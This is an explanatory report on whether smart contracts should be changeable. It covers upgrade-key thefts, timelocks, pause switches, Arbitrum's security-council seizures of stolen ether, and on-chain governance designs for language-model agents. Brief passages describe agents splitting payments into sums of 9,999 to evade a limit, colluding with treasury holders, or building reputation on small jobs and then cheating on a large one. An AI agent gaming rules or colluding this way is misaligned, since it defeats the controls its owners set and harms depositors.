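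A correct proof doesn't lose value in that way, because a cleverer attacker can't find an exception to a theorem. But it covers only the properties somebody thought to state, and it rests on assumptions. Even a perfect proof of Tornado Cash's code in 2020 would have assumed that nobody could compute *k* from *kG*.

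## When is it better that nobody can change the rules?

The owners of the frozen Parity wallets and the depositors in Tornado Cash would have been better off if someone could have changed the code. But a person who can repair a contract can often rob it too, and thieves have taken large sums using powers that developers had kept for repairs. Whether to keep a repair power depends on how the risk of theft compares with the risk of a bug that nobody can fix.

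### A promise that strangers can rely on

ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) explains the point of immutability with an example. A stranger offers to take one ether today and pay back two tomorrow. Nobody should accept this on the stranger's word. But suppose the stranger puts one ether into a contract that takes another from an investor and releases both to that investor after 24 hours. If nobody can change the contract, anyone who can read the code can safely accept.

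If the owner can replace the code, the offer is only as reliable as the owner's promise to honor it. During the 24-hour wait, the owner could install a version whose only function pays everything to the owner. Removing the wait wouldn't solve this, because the owner could see a pending withdrawal and try to get the replacement onto the chain first.

Fixed code protects depositors from a dishonest insider. It also leaves no administrator's key to steal, and nobody gains anything by threatening the operator. The law professor James Grimmelmann, who is sceptical of many claims about smart contracts, grants this point in *All smart contracts are ambiguous* (2019). A robber gains nothing by aiming a gun at a vending machine, but might by aiming it at the technician who has the key to the coin box.

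The pressure can also be lawful. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Tether, which issues a token worth a dollar, froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. Tether could do this only because it had kept the power to block any address. Many people would approve of that freeze, but a holder of the token can't know whose money the next one will cover. An operator without such a power cannot obey an order to freeze money, whether it comes from a court or a kidnapper.

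### Thefts that needed no bug

Bent Finance, a service that paid returns on cryptocurrency deposits, let a single private key control its upgrades. Salehi, Clark and Mannan (2022) report in *Not so immutable* that someone used the key to install code that moved tokens worth $12 million to their own account, then installed a clean version to hide what they had done. Nobody had confirmed whether this person was an outsider who had stolen the key or an insider who already had it, but the depositors' loss was the same either way.

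A multisig is harder to rob, but attackers have done it. In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from the lending project Radiant Capital after compromising the hardware wallets (devices that store keys) of some of its signers. The contracts accepted the signatures as valid. The theft began at 15:46 UTC. By 17:40 Radiant's council had paused its contracts on three networks, and by 22:10 the project had removed the compromised signers. The case is evidence both for and against unchangeable rules, because the attackers got in through one privileged power and the council used another to stop them.

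Signers can also hand over control without losing their keys. OpenZeppelin describes how attackers spent six months deceiving the trading project Drift, whose security council members unknowingly pre-signed transactions that gave the attackers administrative control. The $70 million theft from UPCX also went through an administrator's wallet. An auditor could have read all these contracts and found no error, because the programmers intended them to carry out the administrator's instructions.

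A thief with a privileged key can do more than replace the code. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that someone with an oracle's key could publish false prices, causing lending contracts to sell off borrowers' collateral. Emergency accounts can freeze users' funds, and some can skip a timelock and install new code immediately.

Some widely used contracts cannot be upgraded. The first two versions of the exchange Uniswap still run at their original addresses. The developers released improved versions at new addresses and let users decide whether to move. The ether-exchange contract and the validators' deposit contract, both described earlier, have also lasted for years. These examples show that fixed contracts can work on a large scale, but not how often they do. These contracts perform narrow tasks, and people are more likely to remember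 the contracts that survived.

### How many contracts are really fixed

The loophole described earlier, redirecting a fixed contract to different code, is common. *In Code We Trust* (Fröwis and Böhme, 2017) calls the absence of this loophole "control flow immutability". The paper maps the calls between all contracts on Ethereum and estimates that two in five contracts required users to trust at least one third party.

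Later researchers have mostly counted proxies, thin contracts that, like the Parity wallets, pass each call to a second contract. In an upgradeable proxy, someone can change the second contract's address. In *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2025) examined all 50.8 million contracts deployed by September 2022 and found that 14.2% were proxies. Of these, 32.2% were upgradeable, or about 4.6% of all contracts. This doesn't mean that contracts had become more rigid since 2017, because Fröwis and Böhme looked for any dependence on a changeable address, and a proxy is only one kind.

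The upgradeable share also depends on whether one counts addresses or systems. Salehi and colleagues found 1.4 million proxies in transactions from September 2020 to July 2021, but many were copies, such as those the marketplace OpenSea gave each of its users. Grouping the copies left about 13,000 systems, of which 8,225 (63%) were upgradeable.

The researchers then looked for the administrators of 7,470 of these systems. A single private key controlled 48%, and a recognisable multisig controlled another 13%. The rest had voting contracts or arrangements that the researchers could not identify. The multisig figure may overstate how often control was shared, because one person can hold all the keys.

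Software that detects upgradeable contracts makes mistakes, so these percentages are approximate. Meisami (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns*, found that about 70% of the contracts an earlier program had flagged as upgradeable proxies were false alarms. Salehi and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 contracts by hand and found that all were upgradeable.

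Counting contracts also gives a forgotten experiment the same weight as a large exchange. There is less evidence about big projects, but *87% of Top Solana DeFi Protocols Are Upgradeable*, a small self-published scan by SolScan Research, found that 13 of 15 leading financial projects on Solana had a key that could replace their code.

A contract without an administrator may still run on a network that has one. On networks such as Arbitrum, a bridge contract determines which results count. Salehi and colleagues point out that if someone can upgrade the bridge, every contract on the network is upgradeable in practice. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchains, in which 16 had working functions for freezing funds and another 19 could have added them with minor changes.

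### What a contract cannot foresee

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what should happen in every possible situation. Oliver Hart argued in 1988 that real contracts are always incomplete, because anticipating and negotiating over every event would cost too much. People who sign ordinary contracts can leave some questions for later. Sklaroff argues in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* that smart contracts take away that option.

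Smart contracts lose some of the flexibility of ordinary contracts, both in wording and in enforcement. A company that hires a sales agent can't list everything the agent should do, so it asks for "commercially reasonable efforts" and relies on a court to decide, if necessary, what that meant in the circumstances. A program needs a condition it can compute, so its programmers have to define acceptable performance in advance, when they know least. Enforcement is also less flexible. A lender may let a good customer pay interest late, though the contract doesn't require it. A smart contract will impose the penalty unless someone thought to program the exception.

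Sklaroff's best example is a lawsuit between Ripple and R3, two companies that were developing blockchain products but had used a written contract for their own deal. Ripple had given R3 an option to buy 5 billion of its XRP tokens for $0.0085 each. In return, R3 was to help Ripple's business and negotiate in good faith over a longer partnership. By September 2017 the tokens were worth about $0.20 each and the option about $1 billion, and Ripple said R3 had not met its obligations. A smart contract would have let R3 buy the tokens immediately. But no program could have checked whether R3 had negotiated in good faith, and Ripple would hardly have agreed to leave that condition out.

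Sklaroff concedes that automatic contracts make sense for the simplest agreements, and expects firms to use them for parts of a deal within a broader written contract. A rule that three of five agents must vote yes is that simple. Whoever writes a payment limit, which seems just as simple, might not foresee agents splitting large payments into sums of 9,999, as in the hypothetical example earlier.

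When a contract is incomplete, someone has to fill the gaps, and that person can fill them in their own favour. Companies in the same country can usually rely on a court, but anonymous users in different countries often can't, and in practice whoever holds the administrator's key fills the gaps. These users may be safer with a rule that sometimes gives a bad result than with one that somebody can rewrite.

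Unchangeable code also need not bind its users forever in practice, since they can agree to move to a new contract, as they did at Uniswap, provided they can get their money out of the old one. In *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, Raskin treats resistance to change as a matter of degree. "Strong" smart contracts are prohibitively expensive to change, and "weak" ones are not. Raskin regards both as forms of self-help that the law has no general reason to discourage.

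### Why code still depends on agreement

Grimmelmann's objection applies even to rules whose conditions are exact. Code has a definite meaning only because people have agreed how to run it. For example, the expression `3/2` doesn't by itself determine which answer is right. Python 2.7 gives 1, because it drops the remainder, while Python 3.7 gives 1.5.

The operators of a blockchain's computers can change the shared rules for executing a contract that is already running. Ethereum did this in 2024 when it restricted the self-destruct instruction, so contracts containing that instruction now behave differently although their code is the same. The DAO's terms had a related problem, because they referred to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", which could mean either of two chains after the hard fork. Grimmelmann contrasts the slow drift of meaning in natural language with the "occasional earthquakes"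 of blockchains.

Oracles also bring back ordinary ambiguity. A New York court had to decide whether "chicken" in a sales contract meant only young birds fit for frying or any chicken. A smart contract that paid on delivery would need an oracle to make the same decision.

No smart contract is absolutely unchangeable, but some are much harder to change than others. Changing Ethereum itself takes the cooperation of thousands of people, most of whom have no interest in any particular contract, while one key was enough to change nearly half of the systems that Salehi and colleagues examined. Grimmelmann accepts that smart contracts "do not need to be perfect to be useful", and adds that legal contracts have also depended on social agreement for thousands of years and mostly work.

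### Weighing a bug against a stolen key

The choice can be written as an inequality. It is worth keeping a power of correction if

```
p × r × L > q × M + d

p = chance per year of a harmful bug
L = loss the bug would cause
r = share of that loss that correction would save
q = chance per year that someone steals or abuses the power
M = loss that this would cause
d = yearly cost of having the power
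```

The left side is what the power saves in an average year, and the right side is what it costs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 5%, *r* is 0.6, *q* is 1%, and *L* and *M* are both 100. The power then saves 3 a year and loses 1 to theft or abuse, so it is worth keeping if *d* is less than 2. With *d* at 0.5, the saving is twice the cost. Changing any one of the numbers far enough reverses the answer:

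| Quantity | Assumed value | Better to fix the rules if it |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | 5% | falls below 2.5% |
| *r* | 0.6 | falls below 0.3 |
| *L* | 100 | falls below 50 |
| *q* | 1% | rises above 2.5% |
| *M* | 100 | rises above 250 |
| *d* | 0.5 | rises above 2 |

None of these thresholds is far-fetched, so it matters what is known about the real values.

The share saved, *r*, depends mainly on the kind of failure. After a liveness failure like Parity's, *r* can be close to 1 even years later, because the money is still there. In a theft like Beanstalk's, which took a single transaction, it is close to 0 unless someone notices the danger beforehand. Most thefts fall between these two cases. The attack on Balancer, described earlier, came close to a controlled comparison. The theft succeeded in older pools that nobody could pause any more, but the team was able to pause newer pools and contain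 the loss there.

Elem and Talmon studied 52 emergency interventions for which they could verify the timing and outcome:

| Who intervened | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average containment success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of key holders | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council or committee | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or community decision | 5 | days to weeks | 88% |

The last row is a misleading guide to *r*, because those few cases mostly involved recovering money after someone else had stopped the theft. The whole table also makes intervention look more effective than it is, because it leaves out teams that had the power to intervene but didn't notice the attack.

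Repairs can fail too. Qasse's doctoral thesis, *Immutable Yet Mutable* (2024), found that 38% of upgrades reduced vulnerabilities, while 62% left existing ones in place or added new ones. If a correction saved 60% of the loss but worked only 38% of the time, *r* would be about 0.23, low enough to reverse the answer in the example. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for an emergency, when a team is working on one known fault. But the upgrade machinery also creates mistakes, and *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) reports 31,407 security issues connected with it.

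A designer who used the median loss for *L* would greatly underestimate what a power of correction is worth to a contract that holds a lot of money, because a small share of attacks causes most of the damage. Elem and Talmon counted 601 technical attacks between 2016 and 2026 that an emergency power might in principle have limited. These attacks cost $9.6 billion, an average of about $16 million each, but fewer than 50 of them caused about 80% of the damage. The median theft from financial projects in 2025 was $1.5 million, according to figures from the security company Immunefi in The Block's *Immunefi says DeFi is 'getting safer' as exploit losses fall 74%*.

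Immunefi also found that total losses fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $680 million in 2025. This suggests that *p* × *L* has been falling, although cheap searches by AI agents may push *p* up again. The figures are less useful for *q* × *M*, because Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* excludes losses at exchanges, including those from badly managed keys, from its breakdown of attacks. No source gives a reliable yearly value for *q*, and it probably grows with *M*, because a contract that holds more money gives thieves more reason to spend six months deceiving its signers.

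The cost *d* includes paying people to stay on call and losing business from users who won't trust a contract that others can change. Elem and Talmon treat this distrust as a cost that a project bears even if nobody ever uses that power. Their model also includes the disruption to bystanders when someone pauses a whole system, which belongs in *d* here. But it has no separate term for theft of the power, as happened at Bent Finance.

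Whether the inequality favors fixing a contract's rules can depend on who would otherwise have the power to change them. Take the containment rates for key holders and councils as rough values of *r*, and keep *p* at 5% and *L* and *M* at 100. Suppose that *q*, the yearly chance of theft or abuse, is 2% for a single key and 0.5% for a council, and that *d* is 0.5 for the key and 1 for the council. The key then saves 1.9 and costs 2.5, so fixing the rules is better. The council saves 2.7 and costs 1.5, so it is better than fixing them. The values of *q* and *d* are invented, but they show why a project might be right to destroy a single administrator's key and still be wrong to choose no override over a council.

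It also matters who bears the losses. If the three people responsible for the agents' treasury own all the money in it, they have little reason to give up `setLimit`, because doing so would mainly protect them from their own decisions. If outsiders deposit money too, they must include in *q* the chance that the three will raise the limit and collude with the agents. The three can reasonably judge that chance to be zero, but outsiders can't verify that.

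## How can rules be corrected without letting anyone tamper with them?

A project that keeps the power to correct its contract must decide who holds that power, how quickly they can use it and how much they can change. These decisions determine most of the numbers in the inequality between the risk from a bug and the risk from a stolen key. The power to stop payments is worth less to a thief than the power to redirect them, but it also fixes fewer problems. Large projects therefore tend to combine several mechanisms.

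### Stopping, changing and undoing

*Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2016) starts with the tools that contract law provides for changing or ending an agreement. Termination ends the remaining obligations but leaves past payments alone. Rescission puts both parties back where they were before the agreement. The parties can also modify terms they no longer want, and a court can reform a document that fails to record what they agreed. These tools often fail with a smart contract, because the code keeps running whatever the parties or a court decide. Programmers therefore have to build an equivalent of each tool into the code beforehand.

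Suppose the agents' treasury has paid the wrong supplier every Monday for four weeks. A function that blocks `execute` would stop the payments, and one that changes the recipient would send future payments to the right supplier. Neither would recover the four payments already made, because the treasury can't withdraw money from the supplier's account. Undoing a payment requires either the recipient's consent or control of a lower layer, as in the 2016 hard fork.

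| Mechanism | Who acts | Typical speed | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable code | An administrator or a vote | One transaction, once approved | Everything in the contract |
| Timelock | Nobody, since the wait is automatic | Adds days or weeks | Nothing, but people can leave or object |
| Pause switch | A guardian or monitoring software | Minutes | Whether certain functions run |
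| Expiry date | Nobody | Fixed in advance | How long another power lasts |
| Veto | A guardian or the users | Any time before execution | Whether an approved decision takes effect |
| Security council | A set number of named signers | Hours or days | Often everything |
| New contract | Developers, then each user | Weeks or months | Everything, for those who move |

### Replaceable code behind a fixed address

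In simplified form, the upgradeable proxy described earlier looks like this:

```
contract Proxy
  admin, codeAddress, data

  function upgrade(newAddress)
      require caller is admin
      codeAddress = newAddress

  on any other call:
      run the code at codeAddress, on this contract's data
```

A stolen `admin` key is an obvious danger, but an honest upgrade can also go wrong, because the code finds its data by position, not by name. Suppose the treasury's data sit in numbered slots, with the quorum of 3 in slot 1 and the limit of 10,000 in slot 2. A new version puts a `paused` flag in slot 1 and looks for everything else one slot later, but the stored data haven't moved. The new code then reads the old limit as the quorum, so a payment needs 10,000 yes votes and the five agents can't approve one.

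In July 2022, a clash of this kind let a thief take about 18 million tokens, worth some $6 million, from the music-streaming project Audius. Its developers had stored an administrator's address in the slot where the replaceable code recorded whether set-up was finished. The code read the address as a sign that set-up was still under way, so anyone could run the set-up function again. The thief ran it, rewrote the voting rules and passed a proposal to transfer the tokens. Developers can catch such clashes by testing the new version on a copy of the chain with the contract's real data.

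### Timelocks

A timelock gives people time to inspect an approved change before it takes effect. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Binance's security team spotted a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's treasury of about $1.2 million. Binance helped stop the proposal with fewer than 48 hours left before it could take effect.

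The wait protects users only if

```
T > n + w

T = length of the wait
n = time until somebody notices the problem
w = time users need to leave, or to block the change
```

If users notice after one day and withdrawals take seven, a five-day timelock won't get anyone out.

The same wait also delays repairs. At the end of September 2021, an upgrade at the lending project Compound introduced a mistake in the code that paid rewards in its COMP token, and some users could claim far more than they had earned. Programmers soon knew how to fix it, but every change had to go through about two days of waiting before the vote, three days of voting and a two-day timelock. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, told users that nobody could switch off the rewards and that at most 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million, could be lost.

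That ceiling lasted only a few days, until 3 October, when someone called a public function that topped up the faulty contract from a reserve. This exposed roughly another 200,000 COMP, worth nearly $70 million. Some users returned what they had received, but Compound had to rely on their goodwill.

### Pause switches and expiry dates

Compound had a guardian who could pause borrowing and several other functions, but not rewards. A pause helps only if the programmers foresaw which function might need one and if it comes in time. At Radiant Capital, the council paused the contracts almost two hours after the theft began.

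A pause is safer to give to a few people than the power to replace code, because whoever steals the key can't use it to take the money. They can still hold the money hostage. In the treasury, two time limits would reduce that risk:

```
function pause()
    require caller is guardian
    require today is before lastPauseDate
    pausedUntil = today + 7 days
```

If `execute` fails only until `pausedUntil`, a guardian who loses the key can't leave the treasury frozen forever. Someone who stole the key could renew the pause every week, but not after `lastPauseDate`.

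Balancer's pools had two similar dates. After the first, nobody could start a pause, and after the second, any pause ended by itself. During the theft of November 2025, the team couldn't pause the older pools because they had passed the first date. It put the newer ones into a "recovery mode" that let depositors withdraw their shares.

The expiry dates on the pause power reassured depositors, but they were based on the assumption that a pool's age was evidence of its safety. A better compromise would be to let the power lapse unless depositors voted to renew it, since they could then keep it for as long as the pool held a lot of money. If too few voted, the power would still end, as it did at Balancer.

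### Vetoes

In July 2024, Humpy, the large holder who had directed Balancer's new tokens to his own pools, and a group of allies proposed that Compound move 499,000 COMP, about $24 million, into a vault they controlled. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. The other members negotiated with Humpy during the timelock, and he dropped the proposal in return for a plan to share revenue with token holders. Compound then gave a guardian the power to cancel proposals until a set date.

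A veto is one of the least dangerous powers to give a guardian, because a guardian with only a veto can't take money or install code. But a veto only helps if someone uses it. Anyone could have cancelled the first hostile proposal at Indexed Finance, and nobody did. A guardian can also abuse a veto to block every repair, including a vote to replace the guardian, unless the code exempts that vote.

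Lido, which stakes ether on its users' behalf, gave its depositors a veto in 2025. If depositors lock up 1% of the tokens that represent staked ether, a decision by Lido's voters takes effect later. If they lock up 10%, the decision can't take effect until the protesters have had a chance to withdraw. Critics of The DAO had asked for a similar grace period in 2016, so that the losing side could leave. This suits a system in which the voters are not the people whose money is at risk.

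### Moving to a new contract

Liquity V2, a lending system that opened in January 2025, had no administrator who could replace its core code. In February the developers found a possible fault in the pool that absorbs losses from bad loans. They could only warn depositors, ask them to withdraw, and write a corrected version, which opened at new addresses in May. No user is known to have lost money.

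This was close to the best possible outcome for an unchangeable contract. The developers found the fault before a thief did, the system was only a few weeks old, and users could withdraw their money. The Parity owners couldn't withdraw theirs, so a new contract didn't help them. Even when withdrawal works, some people miss the warning, and other programs may still send money to the old address. A function that moves everyone's money at once would avoid this, but it would need the kind of protection that made The DAO's `newContract` too slow to use.

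### How Arbitrum's council moved ether without the key

Arbitrum's security council has 12 members, and any nine of them can sign to replace the network's core contracts immediately. A thief would therefore need nine keys to take over, and losing four keys would disable the council because only eight would remain.

On 18 April 2026, attackers forged a message to a bridge used by KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token that represents staked ether. The bridge needed only one verifier to approve a message, according to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Travers Smith. The attackers received unbacked rsETH worth about $292 million, used it as collateral to borrow ether, and moved 30,766 ether to Arbitrum.

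Early on 21 April (UTC), the council seized that ether, worth about $71 million. Arbitrum Foundation describes the method, which used one Ethereum transaction:

1. The council replaced the code of the inbox, a contract on Ethereum through which messages enter Arbitrum. The new version had an extra function that could name any address as a message's sender.
2. It sent a message that appeared to come from the thief's address and transferred the ether to an address from which only a further governance action could release it.
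3. It put the inbox's original code back.

If any step had failed, the whole transaction would have failed. The thief's key still worked, but the account was empty. The inbox's code was the same afterward as before. As Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) points out, only the chain's log of events showed that the code had changed in between.

The signing took moments, but it followed what a council member, quoted by Travers Smith, called "countless hours of debates". The council also had information from law enforcement. It acted within about three days of the theft, which was too late for most of the money but before the thief had moved this part.

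### Seven weeks to release it

The council could seize the ether on its own, but only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders could release it. The first release proposal, quoted by Goverland (2026), allowed about 49 days:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Discussion on the forum | 7 |
| Informal vote | 7 |
| Wait before the binding vote | 3 |
| Binding vote | 14, or up to 16 |
| Wait on Arbitrum | 8 |
| Message from Arbitrum to Ethereum | At least 7 |
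| Wait on Ethereum | 3 |

The vote lasts longer if it reaches quorum only in the final two days. This gives members time to respond to many last-minute votes, the "ambush" critics of The DAO had feared.

It makes sense for a seizure to be faster than a release, because a vote can return the money if the council freezes the wrong account, but a payment to the wrong person may be gone for good. The long release process also allows close checking. In the forum thread *[Constitutional] AIP*, a delegate noticed that the transaction would transfer 0.05 ether less than the text specified. The difference, about $100 out of some $65 million, covered the transaction fee. Tornado Cash's voters checked much less carefully in 2023.

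The wait was still a problem for people who had lent ether against worthless rsETH, because they needed the money. Curia, in *Curia Delegate Communication Thread*, voted for release but called the 49-day wait too long. The rescue's organisers planned to borrow replacement funds in the meantime.

On 1 May, a court restraining notice complicated the release. A lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, served it on "Arbitrum DAO" through the DAO's own forum. His clients held old court judgments against North Korea and wanted the ether as payment, arguing that North Korean hackers had stolen it. According to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery*, Aave's company called that argument unproven speculation.

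On 8 May the judge allowed a vote to send the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, a company connected with the lending project. The original plan was to send it to a multisig with signers from four organisations. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), the amended proposal, explains that the restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer, so the company couldn't spend it without the court's permission. OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026) reports that on 13 May the judge asked for more legal argument and had not yet decided who owned the money.

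The seizure had made this lawsuit possible, because a court could give orders to the token holders once they controlled the ether. The creditors had no obvious person to serve with an order while it was in the thief's account.

### Blocking programs before an attack

The council also acts as a precaution. In May 2026 it dealt with the timelock flaw described earlier, and on 2 October it made new activations impossible in practice for Stylus, a feature that runs contracts written as WebAssembly. Many ordinary programming languages can produce this format, but developers must activate a program after storing it on the chain. *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* (채, 2026) attributes the decision to increasingly sophisticated AI-assisted attacks. The council feared that hand-built programs that bypassed the usual tools could slow or stop the network. It had found no attack that could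 steal users' money.

The council did this by raising the activation fee parameter to 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 units, about 18 billion billion, without replacing any code. The rule for activating a program remained, but nobody could afford to use it. Programs that were already active kept running, and none of those on the main network will expire before 20 August 2027. But developers could no longer activate new versions of their programs, and the foundation didn't disclose when the block would end or how many projects it affected.

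Two years earlier the council had dealt with Stylus differently. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) describes two flaws, one of which would have let a single program crash every computer on the network. The council learned of them on 18 September 2024 and had enough signatures by the evening of 22 September. It then waited until 25 September so that operators could install the new software, which the developers released without its source code to avoid revealing the flaws. A public timelock would have defeated this secrecy by letting attackers study the repair before it took effect.

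The council acted in 2024 because of known flaws, and in 2026 because attackers were likely to find unknown ones. The later decision was reasonable because AI agents can now search for flaws cheaply, and it left existing contracts alone. But there will always be unknown flaws, so the council can't use this reason to decide when a block should end.

### The Binance seizure and the December vote

On 30 October 2026 (UTC), the council again used its power to move other people's money, after the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. It took 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's voting token, from an address linked to the thief. Basis Desk explains that the forced transfers also used up the account's next transaction numbers, which invalidated any transactions the thief had signed in advance for those numbers. The seizure also denied the thief the ARB's votes, which could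 have equalled about half of Arbitrum's minimum quorum.

The seized tokens were worth about $31 million at 2 November prices. That is roughly 1% of the $2.86 billion that Binance had recovered or frozen by 1 December, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). Issuers of dollar-linked tokens could act faster because their contracts already had a function for blocking an address. They blocked balances within an hour, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026).

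Binance asked for the Arbitrum funds on 5 November and also estimated 49 days. Three of its companies offered to cover unlimited legal costs for the foundation, the council members and Arbitrum's developers, according to 品傳媒's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). The same article gives the quorum as half of all delegated votes, with a minimum of 150 million and a maximum of 450 million. Undelegated tokens don't raise this quorum, which avoids part of the problem that froze Yam Finance.

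The proposal had exceeded the minimum of 150 million by 2 December, and voting was due to close on 4 December. CoinLab reports that at least 18 more days must follow the vote, so even if the proposal passes, the funds can't move before 22 December, 53 days after the seizure. Any legal restraint could delay them further. On 1 December a court in Abu Dhabi heard that Binance and the Arbitrum Foundation had agreed in principle, and it ordered that returned assets stay separate from Binance's own until their ownership is settled. The price of ether fell by about a quarter between 2 November and 1 December, while nobody could sell the frozen ether.

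### What counts as an emergency

Most people who commented on the April seizure approved of it, including several who objected to the power behind it. On the foundation's forum, Robby Greenfield called it the right decision but pointed out that a council able to impersonate one address could impersonate any. Another participant complained that the council had no published criteria for using the power and asked who could request it. Michael Egorov, the founder of Curve, thought the action may have been justified but that users might reconsider whether such networks were neutral, according to FXStreet's *Arbitrum's $71 million recovery from KelpDAO exploit sparks DeFi debate*.

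Defenders replied that none of this was secret. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, called the power "a documented property of Arbitrum" and of every other major network of its kind. Token holders elect the council every six months, according to Particle.news' *Arbitrum Council Freezes $71 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. Arbitrum's constitution requires the council to justify each emergency action afterwards.

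The constitution limits emergency action to security emergencies, such as a critical vulnerability in one of Arbitrum's own chains, so the critics overstated their case when they said there was no published trigger. But this limit makes the seizures harder to defend, because KelpDAO and Binance lost their money through faults elsewhere, while Arbitrum worked as designed. Users could learn from the documents that nine people could change the network, but not how large a theft, or how much proof, would lead those people to empty an account.

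Clearer criteria matter most when the council makes a mistake. Travers Smith warns that investigators might trace stolen money to an innocent person's address, and that this person could then have a claim against whoever received the money and perhaps against the council. A thief could evade an exact threshold by keeping each account just below it, like the agents who split large payments into sums of 9,999. The council could instead publish the evidence it requires and give the account's owner a fixed period to object before any release. One delegate who voted to release the April ether asked for a standing policy on seized assets.

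Elections don't protect a council from the kind of deception that gave attackers control of Drift. Travers Smith notes that Drift had no timelock on its security council's powers. On 1 April 2026 the attackers drained about $285 million in 31 withdrawals over twelve minutes. Arbitrum's council can also act without a delay, so its main protection is that an attacker would have to deceive nine people.

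### Narrowing a council's powers in stages

L2BEAT, a research group that rates networks built on top of Ethereum, sorts them into three stages according to how much users must trust the people in charge. These are the main requirements that concern control:

| Stage | Who can change the network | What users can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators, without notice | Enough public data to reconstruct the network's records |
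| 1 | A council of at least eight, with 75% agreement and enough outsiders to block a decision; anyone else must give notice | A working system for proving results, and at least seven days to leave before a change the council didn't make |
| 2 | The council can act immediately only on errors that the chain itself can detect | At least 30 days to leave before any other unwanted change |

Arbitrum is at Stage 1, and its council needs nine of twelve signatures to act, which is exactly 75%. Under the stages, a council is temporary support for young software, and its power should narrow as people come to trust the proof system. L2BEAT accepts some uses of that power in the meantime. Its governance team wrote in *[Constitutional] AIP* that it had voted to release the April ether to Aave's company, and that the court had not forced the DAO to choose this course.

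On 2 October, alongside the Stylus block, Arbitrum installed a safeguard contract that resembles what Stage 2 requires. If the proof system accepts two contradictory answers to the same question, one of them must be wrong, and a program can detect the contradiction without anyone's judgement. The contract then holds back messages from Arbitrum to Ethereum, including withdrawals, until the council installs a repair. A separate contract can pause this safeguard but has no other powers.

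No such test could have detected the KelpDAO theft. Arbitrum had correctly processed transfers signed with the thief's key, so its proofs contained no contradiction. Under Stage 2, the council would have had to give at least 30 days' notice before taking the 30,766 ether, and the thief could have moved it on the first day.

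## What on-chain rules have been built for language-model agents?

Developers have put public lists of AI agents on blockchains, and researchers have tested contracts that assign tasks to agents. No published work yet shows language-model agents voting, dividing up work and calling in humans under on-chain rules at any real scale. The fullest design for such a system is in *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a paper from the NetX Foundation, which develops blockchain infrastructure for agents. A month earlier, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposed a larger scheme on the same principles. Two simpler systems have got further in practice: ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for listing agents, and the task-assignment system in *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Chen et al., 2025).

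| Design | What it puts on a blockchain | Who can change the rules | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8004 | Lists of agents, feedback about them and checks of their work | The owner of the registry contracts | In use |
| Chen and colleagues' system | Task assignment and reputation scores | The researchers, by deploying new contracts | Prototype, tested in simulation |
| AgentCity | Voting procedures, task contracts, payments and human oversight | Humans for the top two tiers, agents for the third | Proposal, with a five-agent pilot |
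| Ruan's larger scheme | Similar functions, on a purpose-built chain | A political institution within the scheme | Proposal |

### Lists of agents and reputation scores

ERC-8004 defines three registries. One gives each agent a number and a link to a description of what it does, another stores feedback from its clients, and the third records the results of outside checks. The registries help strangers find an agent and decide whether to hire it, but they contain no rules for voting or escalation. They have run on Ethereum since January 2026. Their published code lets an owner upgrade the contracts, so anyone who relies on an agent's record must also trust that owner.

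Chen and colleagues connected GPT-4 agents to contracts that chose an agent for each task by its reputation, skills and workload. Over repeated rounds, the agents began to specialise. Ruan and Zhang, who put the scale of that test at 20 agents, adopt its reputation formula for AgentCity:

```
new reputation = w × old reputation + (1 − w) × score on latest task
```

If *w* is 0.8, a perfect job raises an agent's reputation from 0.5 to 0.6, and a complete failure lowers it from 0.9 to 0.72. The formula doesn't include the task's value, so an agent could build a good reputation on small jobs and then cheat on a large one. AgentCity's agents couldn't vote to change *w*.

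### AgentCity's three tiers

AgentCity is for agents that belong to different people. Each owner can put rules only in their own agent's prompt, but a contract on a public chain can bind all the agents without putting one owner in charge. This is the best reason for using a blockchain, because a company that owned every agent could enforce the same rules on its own server.

| Tier | What it covers | Who can change it |
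|---|---|---|
| Foundational contracts | The system's purpose, hard limits, identities and reputations | Humans |
| Meta-contracts | Procedures for voting, doing the work and settling disputes | Humans, in the current version |
| Operational contracts | The tasks, budgets, deadlines and quality standards of one job | Agents, by vote |

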